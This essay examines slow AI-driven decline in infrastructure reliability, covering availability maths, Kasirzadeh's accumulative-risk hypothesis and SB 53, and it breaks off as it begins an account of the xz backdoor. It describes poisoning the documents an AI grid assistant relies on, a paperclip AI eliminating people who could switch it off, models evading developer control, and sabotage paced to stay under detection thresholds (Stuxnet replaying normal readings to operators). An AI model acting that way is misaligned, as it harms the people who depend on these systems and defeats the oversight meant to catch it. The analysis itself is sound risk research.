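# Slow degradation of infrastructure reliability as an AI threat model

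## What slow degradation is and how reliability is measured

Slow degradation of infrastructure reliability is one way AI might do large-scale harm. In this threat model (a detailed description of what could go wrong and how), power, health care, payments, transport and software fail more often or for longer over months or years, and nobody can say with confidence why. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead describe one decisive event, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system seizing power. Much of the vocabulary for the slow version comes from people who run power grids and large websites, because they have long had to measure failure.

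A blackout is easy to date, as when the power systems of continental Spain and Portugal went down completely at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the collapse took about 90 seconds, and restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Two weeks later ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up an expert panel, which eventually had 49 members. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's final report, which appeared almost eleven months after the event. According to the report, the blackout resulted from interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and a chain of generators disconnecting in Spain.

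GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code and work on it together, has become less reliable, but no single month marks the start of the decline. Its monthly availability reports list 25 incidents that degraded its services in the first ten months of 2025 (GitHub, 2026), and the reports for the same months of 2026 add up to 60. The 2026 counts vary from month to month, with two incidents in January, ten in April and six in June. GitHub's Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, listed two for September and eight for October, so anyone who looked only at September might have thought the trouble was over.

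Some of that rise may reflect fuller reporting, since in April 2026 GitHub promised to post incidents "both large and small" on its status page. The site is also handling far more work. *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (GitHub, 2026) gives 2.9 billion commits (saved changes to code) a month, up from 1.4 billion in April, and GitHub says AI agents that write software are the main driver of its growth. It has also been moving its systems into Microsoft's cloud, which carries its own risks. GitHub has published an explanation for each of the nine incidents in May 2026. Six began with its own operations: two database migrations, a routine expansion of server capacity, bad data left behind by a repair, a routing change and a planned switchover. The other three were caused by a counter that reached its maximum value, an automated review system that suspended an account GitHub itself needed,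 and a fault at an outside supplier of AI models. Even if all nine explanations are correct, they don't explain why there were nine incidents that May and three the May before.

### The basic terms

Chronic degradation is a lasting rise in how often, how long or how badly a service fails, with no single event that marks it. Acute catastrophe is severe harm from one identifiable event or a short chain of events. The Resilient Cities Network's *What is Urban Resilience?* makes a similar distinction for cities. It classes earthquakes and terrorist attacks as acute shocks, and recurrent flooding and high unemployment as chronic stresses, which make the shocks worse when they come. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis applies much the same idea to AI, proposing that many smaller AI-caused harms could erode resilience until a trigger causes irreversible collapse.

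Resilience is the ability to maintain essential functions during failures and to recover afterward. A family with a torch, a camping stove and some bottled water has some resilience. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts distinguishes resilience from reliability, which concerns how a grid performs in ordinary conditions. Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* adopts the US Department of Homeland Security's definition of resilience, which also includes adapting to changed conditions. Adaptation matters more than usual in slow degradation, because there may be no normal state to return to afterward.

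Attribution means establishing what or who caused a failure. A damp patch on a ceiling, for example, can be hard to attribute because the water could be coming from the roof, a pipe or the neighbour's bath.

People confuse common-mode failures with cascades, since both involve several systems failing at once. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail because they share the same weakness. For example, two alarm clocks plugged into the same wall socket both fail to ring after a power cut. In a cascade, a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. Lewis and Petit give the example of an electricity substation that supplies both homes and a water utility's pumping stations, so when the substation fails, the homes lose water as well as power. A second power supply for the pumps would prevent this cascade, while preventing the common-mode failure would require running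 the clocks on separate power sources.

AI could add to both. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, that otherwise unconnected organisations may rely on the same model, software libraries or cloud provider. A compromise there could reach all of them. Shared models and data can also carry a failure from one infrastructure to another along paths that a map of pipes and cables would not show.

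### Availability and the arithmetic of dependence

Availability is the share of time in which a service works. Two averages determine it. Mean time between failures, or MTBF, runs from the start of one failure to the start of the next. Mean time to repair, or MTTR, runs from the start of a failure until users have normal service again. Google engineers, in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, write the relation with mean time to failure (MTTF), which is the working time before a failure comes:

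availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

The sum in the denominator is the MTBF, so the share of time lost is simply MTTR divided by MTBF. (Some engineers use MTBF for the working time alone. For a service that seldom fails the difference is tiny.)

A service that fails every 1,000 hours and needs one hour to repair is down about a thousandth of the time, so its availability is 99.9 percent. Availability drops to 99.8 percent if the service starts failing every 500 hours, or if it fails no more often but each repair takes two hours. More frequent faults and slower repairs have different causes, which is a reason to look at both the average time between failures and the average repair time. Google Cloud (2017) similarly recommends considering how often users will meet a failure and how long it will last, as well as the total downtime, when setting a target.

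A service can have a high availability percentage and still be down for hours each year. Google's *Availability Table* lists the downtime allowed per year as 8.76 hours at 99.9 percent and 52.6 minutes at 99.99 percent. GitHub's outage of 17 August 2026 lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, which would use up nearly nine tenths of a year's allowance at 99.9 percent.

Few tasks depend on only one service. Suppose a pharmacy can fill a prescription only when ten services all work: electricity, the internet connection, the login system, the insurer's database, the card network and so on. Each is available 99.9 percent of the time, and they fail independently. The chance that all ten are working at a given moment is

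0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

The pharmacy therefore cannot fill prescriptions for about 1 percent of the year, or roughly 87 hours. (Ten times 8.76 hours is 87.6, but the total is slightly lower because some outages overlap.) Ten is a plausible number, since the Google engineers estimate that a typical service has five to ten critical dependencies. Their rule of thumb is that each dependency needs one more nine than the service it supports.

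If each of the ten slips from 99.9 to 99.8 percent, each operator's downtime grows by less than nine hours a year, which a couple of bad weeks could explain. The pharmacy's lost time doubles to about 174 hours, more than a week. None of the ten operators measures that total, and the pharmacist probably doesn't either.

Shared faults can make total downtime shorter or longer than the assumption of independence predicts. If a single fault caused all the downtime of all ten services, they would fail together and the pharmacy would lose only 8.76 hours a year. With backups, shared faults increase downtime. If a database has three independent copies, each available 99.9 percent of the time, and any one of them is enough to keep it running, all three would in theory be out together for about three hundredths of a second a year. The Google engineers warn that real failures are never wholly independent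 and that actual availability is far lower than this calculation implies. A weakness shared by all the copies can make the backups nearly worthless even while each component meets its own target.

### One long outage or many short ones

A service that is down for 87 hours in a year has an availability of about 99 percent, whether those hours are spread out or consecutive. If they are consecutive, the outage lasts three days and fifteen hours. Batteries run out, food spoils, and people can no longer put off payments and appointments as they could if the outage lasted only an afternoon.

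If 87 hours of downtime in a year come as one-hour outages, there is one roughly every four days. A decent battery covers most of them. But each outage interrupts whatever was under way, and if a laboratory or production line needs an extra hour to restart, it loses 174 hours of work to the short outages, compared with 88 to a single 87-hour outage. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is about 100 hours with the short outages and 8,760 with the long one, and the mean time to repair (MTTR) is one hour and 87 hours respectively. An 87-hour outage of anything important would probably bring an inquiry, as the Iberian blackout did, while each short outage might bring only a repair ticket.

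*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) compares ten seconds of failure at the top of every hour with a single six-hour outage each quarter. Both add up to about six hours of downtime a quarter. The paper describes the ten-second failures as a fairly minor nuisance, because users can just try again, and the six-hour outage as a serious loss of working time. That seems right for the email and office software studied at Google, but it is less clear for a train signalling system. The paper proposes calculating availability over time windows of many lengths, so that short, frequent failures can be distinguished from rare, long ones.

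A reliability measure can also miss how severe a problem is. Google's contract for its office software counted the service as down only when more than 5 percent of user requests failed, so a 5 percent error rate counted the same as no errors, and 5.1 percent counted the same as 99. In GitHub's incident of 4 May 2026, errors peaked at about 1.3 percent of requests across the site, but pull requests, the feature programmers use to propose changes, worked badly enough that GitHub gave them its red status. A site-wide 5 percent rule would have recorded no downtime. Under such a rule, a service could get worse for quite a while before any downtime was recorded.

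### How the power industry counts

Electricity companies measure the duration and frequency of power interruptions separately. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the total time the average customer goes without power in a year. The State of Michigan's *Distribution system reliability metrics* defines it as the total minutes of interruption for all customers divided by the number of customers served. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the number of interruptions per customer per year.

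EWEB, a public utility in Eugene, Oregon, gives the example of a blown fuse that cuts power to 10 of a utility's 10,000 customers for 50 minutes. That is 500 customer-minutes, which adds 0.05 minutes to SAIDI. If the same fuse blew every week for a year, each of those ten customers would lose about 43 hours of power, but SAIDI would rise by only 2.6 minutes.

Storms can dominate these figures. *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), reports that Americans went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, with 80 percent of that time due to hurricanes and other major events. The remainder, about two hours, hardly changes from year to year. Utilities therefore also report the indices without "major event days", which makes a slow decline easier to spot.

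Electricity in Puerto Rico has become less reliable. According to EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026), the average customer there lost 36 hours of power in 2025 outside major events, 19 percent more than the year before. Such interruptions have doubled in frequency since 2021, to almost 16 a year, and lasted a little over two hours each on average in 2025. The agency does not mention AI in its account. Losing 36 hours a year means 99.6 percent availability, compared with nearly 99.98 percent for the mainland's two hours, so availability percentages can make a large difference in daily life look negligible. Major events added only about one more interruption per customer, but another 23 hours without power.

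A day counts as a major event day when outages exceed a threshold calculated from the same system's previous five years. If a grid keeps getting worse, the threshold rises, so days that would once have counted as exceptional are included in the ordinary figures. SAIDI also leaves out momentary interruptions, however many there are.

### Four ways AI could lower reliability

Sabotage is the most direct route. A person, or an AI system with access to code or controls, could cause faults on purpose and make them look like wear or bad luck. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant relies on, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the repair. The cases of sabotage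 disguised as ordinary faults are examples of this route, and they are the hardest to attribute because someone is trying to hide the cause.

AI could also lower MTBF by making attacks more frequent, without making any of them more severe. Thapa and colleagues expect it to lower the cost of an attack, let more people mount one and give defenders less time to respond. Ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that its operators can demand payment, is the most relevant example, especially in hospitals.

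A third route requires no attacker, because AI can reduce reliability by increasing the number of changes engineers make. Any change to a system can break it, and the change failure rate is the share of changes that cause a fault. A team that makes 100 changes a month with a 2 percent failure rate causes two faults. If AI lets it make 300 changes of the same quality, it causes six, and if hurried testing pushes the rate to 3 percent, it causes nine. After two outages in August, GitHub acknowledged that its operating practices had not kept up with the pace and complexity of change, although it traced the outages themselves to a lack of capacity. The clearest example of this route is the rushed repair of software flaws that AI has found, since a rushed repair can cause a fault but leaving a known flaw open is also dangerous.

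The last route is physical strain on shared resources. GitHub's outage of 17 August is a small example. Traffic reached a new peak, one component in a data center failed to scale, and the overload spread until users could not log in. During the recovery, some software kept retrying failed requests, which added to the load. A larger example is the effect of AI data centers on the stability of power grids. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) note in *Load-Bearing* that data centers and utilities depend on each other, because data centers need power and water, and utilities increasingly use AI to run their systems. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer chances for a person to step in when something fails.

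## The argument for slow failure as a separate route to AI catastrophe

A service that gets worse over several years harms its users, but it isn't obviously a catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that enough smaller AI-caused harms could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. Most writers on AI have expected such a catastrophe to be sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in total.

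### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis, which holds that the existential risk from superintelligent AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or damage humanity cannot recover from. Her example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine takes over computers, factories and energy supplies to make more paperclips, and it may eliminate people because they could switch it off. A single cause affects every part of society, and the machine becomes harder to stop as it gains resources.

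Under her accumulative hypothesis, the trigger causes irreversible collapse only because many less severe disruptions have already weakened society. She compares this build-up to climate change, in which greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies a whole by tracing how its parts affect one another, to explain how small disruptions could add up. A disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model, spreads to other systems that depend on it. Those systems may amplify the error by building on the faulty output, or the effects may return to where the trouble began and make it worse. Eventually the whole may reach a threshold beyond which another small disturbance causes a large and sudden change.

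In the accumulative case, many AI systems cause disturbances, each affecting only some parts of the economy, politics or the military. These disturbances then interact and reinforce one another. As they do, society gets worse at correcting itself, so each new problem is more likely to add to the damage than to prompt a repair.

This is a general description of how complex systems fail that would apply equally well to a banking crisis. It doesn't show that AI is pushing any real system toward a threshold. Kasirzadeh leaves locating thresholds to later research and suggests that computer simulations could help test the hypothesis.

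### The scenario for 2040

Her worked example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and misinformation have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices such as refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids and communications with growing sophistication.

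Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that they struggle to restore order. AI systems in health care and communications begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

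Slow infrastructure failure plays only a small part in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Trust, employment and markets decay for years, and attacks on power grids become more sophisticated, but she doesn't describe power cuts getting longer or more frequent before the final attack. Chronic degradation of power or health care would still fit her hypothesis, since it too could erode resilience.

### Whether the trigger makes this a single-event model

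A sceptic could say that the accumulative hypothesis describes a single event preceded by a long build-up, since every disaster has background conditions. Engineers who assess flood risk already consider the state of the levees, and they don't need a second theory of floods for levees neglected for twenty years. Kasirzadeh's scenario is especially open to this objection, because a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be an acute catastrophe in almost any year.

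The two hypotheses do differ in that Bostrom's paperclip machine would have ruined even a society in good condition, while an accumulative trigger would not. If the trigger had never happened, some other shock would probably have had the same effect later. Kasirzadeh writes elsewhere in the paper that a modest disturbance could be enough once systems are fragile, and her scenario would have been more convincing with one. Spain and Portugal recovered from the Iberian blackout of 2025 within a day. If a similar blackout in a weakened country lasted for months, investigators would learn more from studying the weakness than the first fault.

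An invented example shows how much background conditions can affect risk. Suppose that power cuts longer than 24 hours hit a hospital once every 5 years on average, and cuts longer than 72 hours once every 50 years. With 72 hours of generator fuel, the hospital loses all power about once in 50 years. If unreliable deliveries shrink its reserve to 24 hours, it loses all power about once in 5 years. The risk has risen tenfold, although the grid is no worse. An inquiry into the next blackout might correctly blame a storm but miss that the smaller fuel reserve had made storms much more dangerous.

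Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses financial crises as a model of accumulative risk in her commentary *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept absorbing shocks, and individual failures did not lead to stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, a shock could spread through the connections between banks and cause a crisis that no single bank was powerful enough to cause alone.

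Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 to make a similar point. US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value in the process. The shift to high-speed automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years. The rebound also shows that a system can become fragile, collapse suddenly and still recover, so evidence of fragility is not enough to show permanent loss.

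Only the claim about collapse depends on a triggering event. When a pharmacy relies on ten slowly declining services, its customers go without medicine more often, even if nothing worse happens later.

### Adaptation and resistance

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and other writers on gradual AI risk have largely left out people's tendency to act when their lives get worse. In their accounts, he says, feedback only reinforces the danger, and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He finds this hard to reconcile with history. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, and some opponents have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data.

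Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, because their laws and institutions differ. He thinks regions are more likely to diverge, with backlash or tighter control in some places, than to follow one global path. Fear of advanced AI could redirect its development before the technology arrives, a possibility he calls the "social singularity".

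The objection looks even stronger when applied to infrastructure. Households that keep losing power can buy batteries, businesses can add backup systems, and voters can replace a government. South Africans adapted in many ways during their years of power cuts. Uneven decline would also help. If hospitals deteriorated in one country but not in its neighbour, the neighbour could send aid, and its hospitals would be evidence that the decline was avoidable.

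Jedlička overstates part of his case, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she mentions that negative feedback, which dampens a disturbance, might eventually fail to contain the damage. But he is right about her 2040 scenario, in which hardly anyone manages to repair anything.

Defenders of the slow route have a better reply: people need to know what to resist before they can resist it effectively. The textile workers could see the looms, but in chronic degradation, people may notice that the hospital's computers keep failing without knowing whether to blame an AI-written update, an old server, a shortage of technicians or an attacker. They may protest against the wrong thing, or buy a generator and stop complaining. Vredenburgh's banks also adapted, by borrowing from one another, which made it easier to ignore the falling reserves.

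Some of the social processes that Jedlička describes could also make the decline worse. One is lock-in, where earlier choices become too expensive or awkward to reverse, as might happen to a hospital that has rebuilt its work around one AI supplier. Conflict over AI could lead to sabotage of the systems people depend on. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected themselves in the past, but that does not guarantee they will when facing AI that is more capable than people. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

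Adaptation therefore makes a long, steady decline into collapse less likely, mainly where people can identify the fault and have the means to fix it. It protects much less against faults that nobody can explain.

### Rare disasters and expected loss

Someone allocating a safety budget might accept all of this and still give slow degradation low priority. Suppose worse infrastructure is certain to cause 10,000 extra deaths a year for ten years, or 100,000 in total, while an engineered pandemic has a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people in the same decade. The pandemic's expected toll is 1 million deaths, ten times as many. With numbers like these, even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic could save more lives than a large improvement in reliability.

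The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out how degradation could make a pandemic worse. Struggling hospitals would treat fewer pandemic patients, and unreliable transport would delay vaccines. If that raised the pandemic's toll by a fifth, to 120 million, the expected toll would rise by 200,000 deaths, twice as many as the degradation would cause directly. Someone who cares only about rare disasters would therefore still have a reason to care about slow decline.

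*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) puts the general point mathematically. One can add the expected losses in different sectors even when those sectors depend on one another, as long as the estimates use the same units and count no loss twice. But each estimate has to account for conditions in the other sectors. An estimate of hospital deaths that assumes a reliable grid will be too low if the grid is getting worse.

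All the figures in the pandemic example are invented, including the most important one, the increase of a fifth. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still lack good methods for calculating how smaller risks combine. Until someone measures the effect, the case for prioritizing slow degradation over rare disasters remains weak, although the case for studying it is fairly good.

Vredenburgh adds a problem for anyone who assesses AI systems one at a time. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that we should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. One more AI system in a water company adds very little risk and may bring real benefits, so it would probably be acceptable under the principle. Applying the principle to all such systems together might instead justify caution. The principle doesn't specify how many decisions to consider at once, and officials who approve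 systems individually may never consider their combined risk.

### A distinct threat or an existential one

Sienicki and Sienicki also raise the most serious difficulty for the accumulative hypothesis, which is that the damage might not be permanent. They distinguish three existential outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but can never regain meaningful influence over the future. Widespread infrastructure failure does not by itself amount to any of these. Billions of people could suffer terribly, and civilization could stay in ruins for centuries, without the loss being permanent. Recovery would require only enough capacity for a viable human future, not the restoration of today's institutions.

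They express the risk that runs through a catastrophe as

existential risk through catastrophe = p × (1 − Q)

p is the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe caused at least partly by AI, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if that catastrophe happens. The formula is a way to keep track of the separate claims, not an estimate of the danger. If p is 10 percent and Q is 99 percent, the existential risk from this route is 0.1 percent.

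Defenders of the accumulative hypothesis can use the same formula. If years of degradation lowered Q from 99 to 95 percent, the existential risk would rise fivefold to 0.5 percent, even if catastrophes became no more likely. Such a fall is at least conceivable. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two catastrophes with similar immediate losses could lead to very different futures if only one left people with the knowledge and organization to rebuild. A long decline might drive away experienced engineers or use up spare parts. Failures can also obstruct their own repair, as when a communications breakdown delays the crews sent to fix it.

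But a lower chance of recovery still needs an explanation, because engineers can train successors and factories can make new parts. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a regional crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but it is a weak example of irreversible collapse because societies kept functioning and recovered from most of the disruption. A stronger reply might be that a global collapse would leave no unaffected region to send help. That would still not explain why the survivors could not rebuild over several generations, and the 2040 scenario ends before addressing that question.

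Chronic degradation could be a distinct threat without being an existential one. It is a distinct threat if serious harm can build up without a single defining event, so that people watching only for such events could miss it. The reliability records of GitHub and Puerto Rico's grid show that a service can decline in this way, although neither record shows AI deliberately causing harm. The claim that chronic degradation is an existential threat also requires a collapse and a convincing reason why recovery would be impossible.

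The evidence for the existential claim is much weaker. Kasirzadeh allows for a more modest reading of her hypothesis, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which is easier to defend because it doesn't require permanent collapse. Ten years of failing hospitals and power supplies could kill a great many people even if every service eventually recovered.

### Loss of service and loss of influence

Writers often group slow infrastructure failure with the gradual loss of human influence over society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need employees and customers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor. If AI does most of the work, institutions will have less reason to care what people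 want. People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies that profit from AI would have growing resources to influence politics too.

People could lose control to AI systems without any infrastructure failing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment in which people remain wealthy, perhaps through government payments or investment income, while AI systems make more and more of the important decisions. Power cuts could become rarer every year as this happened. Conversely, people in a country with daily power cuts may still be able to vote out the government and replace the managers of the electricity company.

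The two dangers overlap in what Kulveit and colleagues call "absolute" disempowerment. An economy organized around AI might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive, because people no longer have enough money to make maintenance worthwhile. Their power and water would become less reliable, but the underlying problem would be that they could no longer insist on repairs. In the slow degradation considered here, people generally still have the authority to order repairs but have difficulty working out what is wrong.

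Confusing the two can lead to the wrong remedy. Chin defines "gradual loss of control" in nearly the same terms as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, with small disruptions weakening society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. But Chin's example comes from Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI displaces workers, who then lose their autonomy and can't afford basic necessities. Chin suggests managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Those measures might help displaced workers but would do little for a hospital whose backup generator doesn't start.

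Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for catastrophe leaves out cases in which people gradually and permanently lose influence without any civilization-scale disaster, so they add the probability of those cases separately.

### How California's law counts harm

A law can leave out slow harm by how it defines catastrophe. California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that the bill is meant to make these companies disclose what their systems can do and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk therefore affects which dangers the companies have to write about.

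According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise "from a single incident". The law firm Goodwin's guide to the law, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives the same thresholds and single-incident condition.

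Suppose faulty AI-written updates cause 200 separate hospital outages over three years, and each outage contributes to one death and $6 million in property damage. The total is 200 deaths and $1.2 billion in damage, which exceeds both thresholds. Each outage is far below both, so the definition would not cover them if each counts as its own incident. Much of the cost of a real outage might not count either, since cancelled appointments and lost working hours are not obviously property damage.

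Replacing "a single incident" with "a series of related incidents" would solve only part of the problem. The definition also requires the model to have done one of a few listed acts, including helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. An ordinary software update that an engineer approved in good faith is none of these. According to Goodwin, the definition also excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and a material contribution is hard to prove when nobody knows why a service keeps failing.

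One practical reason for the narrow wording is that a company can usually tell whether a single incident killed more than 50 people. To apply a threshold to slow harm, it would have to estimate how many failures would have happened without AI, which it might have no reliable way to do. The definition is harder to apply to deliberate sabotage. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused hundreds of small faults over a year, a court could reasonably treat them as one incident or as hundreds.

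## Sabotage made to look like ordinary faults

People have spent a year causing small faults in someone else's infrastructure, but no AI system is known to have done so. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked machinery at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in the late 2000s. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

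### Stuxnet at Natanz

Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms that reactors and bombs need. Its standard centrifuge, the IR-1, often broke even without sabotage.

Stuxnet contained two attacks on these centrifuges. The earlier one secretly closed valves in six of the 18 groups of linked centrifuges in the plant's first module, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). This raised the gas pressure, which put extra stress on the rotors. The later attack occasionally pushed the rotors outside their normal range of speeds. Both attacks made the centrifuges wear out sooner.

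During the valve attack, the malware also controlled the monitoring system and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. An engineer who checked the records after a centrifuge broke would have found nothing unusual, and that centrifuge model had a bad reputation. The Institute, a Washington research group that follows nuclear programs, thinks the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

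The valve attack was apparently active by late 2007. Outsiders did not discover Stuxnet until June 2010, when a Belarusian antivirus company looked into why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. Most researchers then concentrated on the speed attack, and the security company Symantec did not establish what the early version had done until 2013.

In *More on Stuxnet*, the security expert Schneier (2013) describes the valve attack as roughly ten times as complex and stealthy as the speed attack, which came years later and was discovered fairly quickly. Langner (2013), a German specialist in industrial control systems who studied Stuxnet for three years, concludes that nobody would have found the valve attack if its makers had not followed it with the cruder speed attack. The known cases of disguised sabotage are those in which the disguise failed, so they are very weak evidence of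 how many others there have been.

Nuclear inspectors saw that something had changed but could not tell why. They counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, the most up to then, according to the Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, judged that this was more breakage than expected even for the IR-1 centrifuge, during a long period of poor performance. Although researchers had been studying Stuxnet for six months when the paper was published, Albright and his co-authors called their assessment preliminary and said only that Stuxnet could have been the cause.

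### The dispute over the delay

Analysts disagree about how far Stuxnet set Iran back, partly because they measured different things. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) found in November that Iran's monthly output of low-enriched uranium did not seem much affected, though totals covering several months could have hidden a shorter dip. A later Institute report, quoted by Iran Times, called the attack's effect significant. It concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program at Natanz in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster, quoted only the part about the uranium.

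The Institute also thought the Iranians were unlikely to have known what was breaking their centrifuges. They probably limited the damage mainly by shutting down many groups of machines for months. This would have protected the machines but also stopped them from enriching uranium, so the shutdowns may have caused some of the delay.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear program back by about two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) finds the evidence of damage circumstantial and suggests that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. These estimates depend on how quickly Iran would have expanded enrichment without Stuxnet. Nobody can say reliably, because the IR-1 centrifuge was a poor machine and Iran was still learning to run it in large numbers.

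### Why a saboteur might prefer slow damage

Langner believes Stuxnet's makers could have destroyed a large number of centrifuges at once but chose not to. Iran would have known it was under attack, and it could have replaced the centrifuges because it could already mass-produce the IR-1 and had thousands in stock. He thinks slow wear also had the advantage of making Iranian engineers doubt their own competence and their plant's design. They might spend months improving a part that had nothing wrong with it.

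Slow damage can also do more harm in total before anyone notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75 machines at a large plant break in an average month. If the breakages are independent, the monthly count will typically vary by about √75, or roughly 9, from chance alone. A saboteur who breaks r extra machines a month has broken r × n of them after n months, while the chance variation in the total has grown only to √(75n). If the engineers become suspicious once the excess is twice the chance variation, that happens when

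r × n = 2√(75n), or n = 300 / r²

A saboteur who breaks r extra machines a month has broken r × n = 300 / r machines by the time the engineers become suspicious, n months later. Halving the rate therefore doubles the damage. At ten extra breakages a month, the engineers become suspicious after three months, when 30 machines have been broken. At five a month, they take a year, and the saboteur breaks 60.

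This assumes that the engineers know the normal rate exactly, which they seldom do with new equipment. Uncertainty about it would give the saboteur more time. But breaking 60 machines adds little in a year when about 900 would have broken anyway. A saboteur who wanted to stop the plant would have to work faster and accept a greater risk of detection, or do the same thing at many plants. Slow sabotage therefore suits a patient attacker who can benefit from modest losses.

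Once the engineers are suspicious, they still have to find out whether a person is responsible, since a bad batch of bearings would produce the same excess. A government that cannot show who damaged its plant will find it hard to justify retaliating, which gives states another reason to prefer slow damage. People can also mistake ordinary faults for sabotage. Critics suspected this when managers at Eskom, South Africa's power company, blamed sabotage for breakdowns at badly maintained plants.

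The idea of quiet sabotage predates Stuxnet. In April 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, malware with components dating from 2005. It altered programs that perform high-precision engineering calculations so that they gave slightly wrong answers. Its makers also designed it to spread through a site, so an engineer who checked a result by repeating the calculation on a second computer could get the same wrong answer, a deliberate common-mode failure. An engineer who did spot an error might reasonably blame silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware gives a wrong result without signalling an error.

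### The xz backdoor

Stuxnet required a state's resources and detailed knowledge of one plant, but a contributor to a small piece of free software came close to compromising a large number of servers with little more than patience. The software, xz, compresses files and comes with most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. A Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, had maintained xz for years as an unpaid volunteer.

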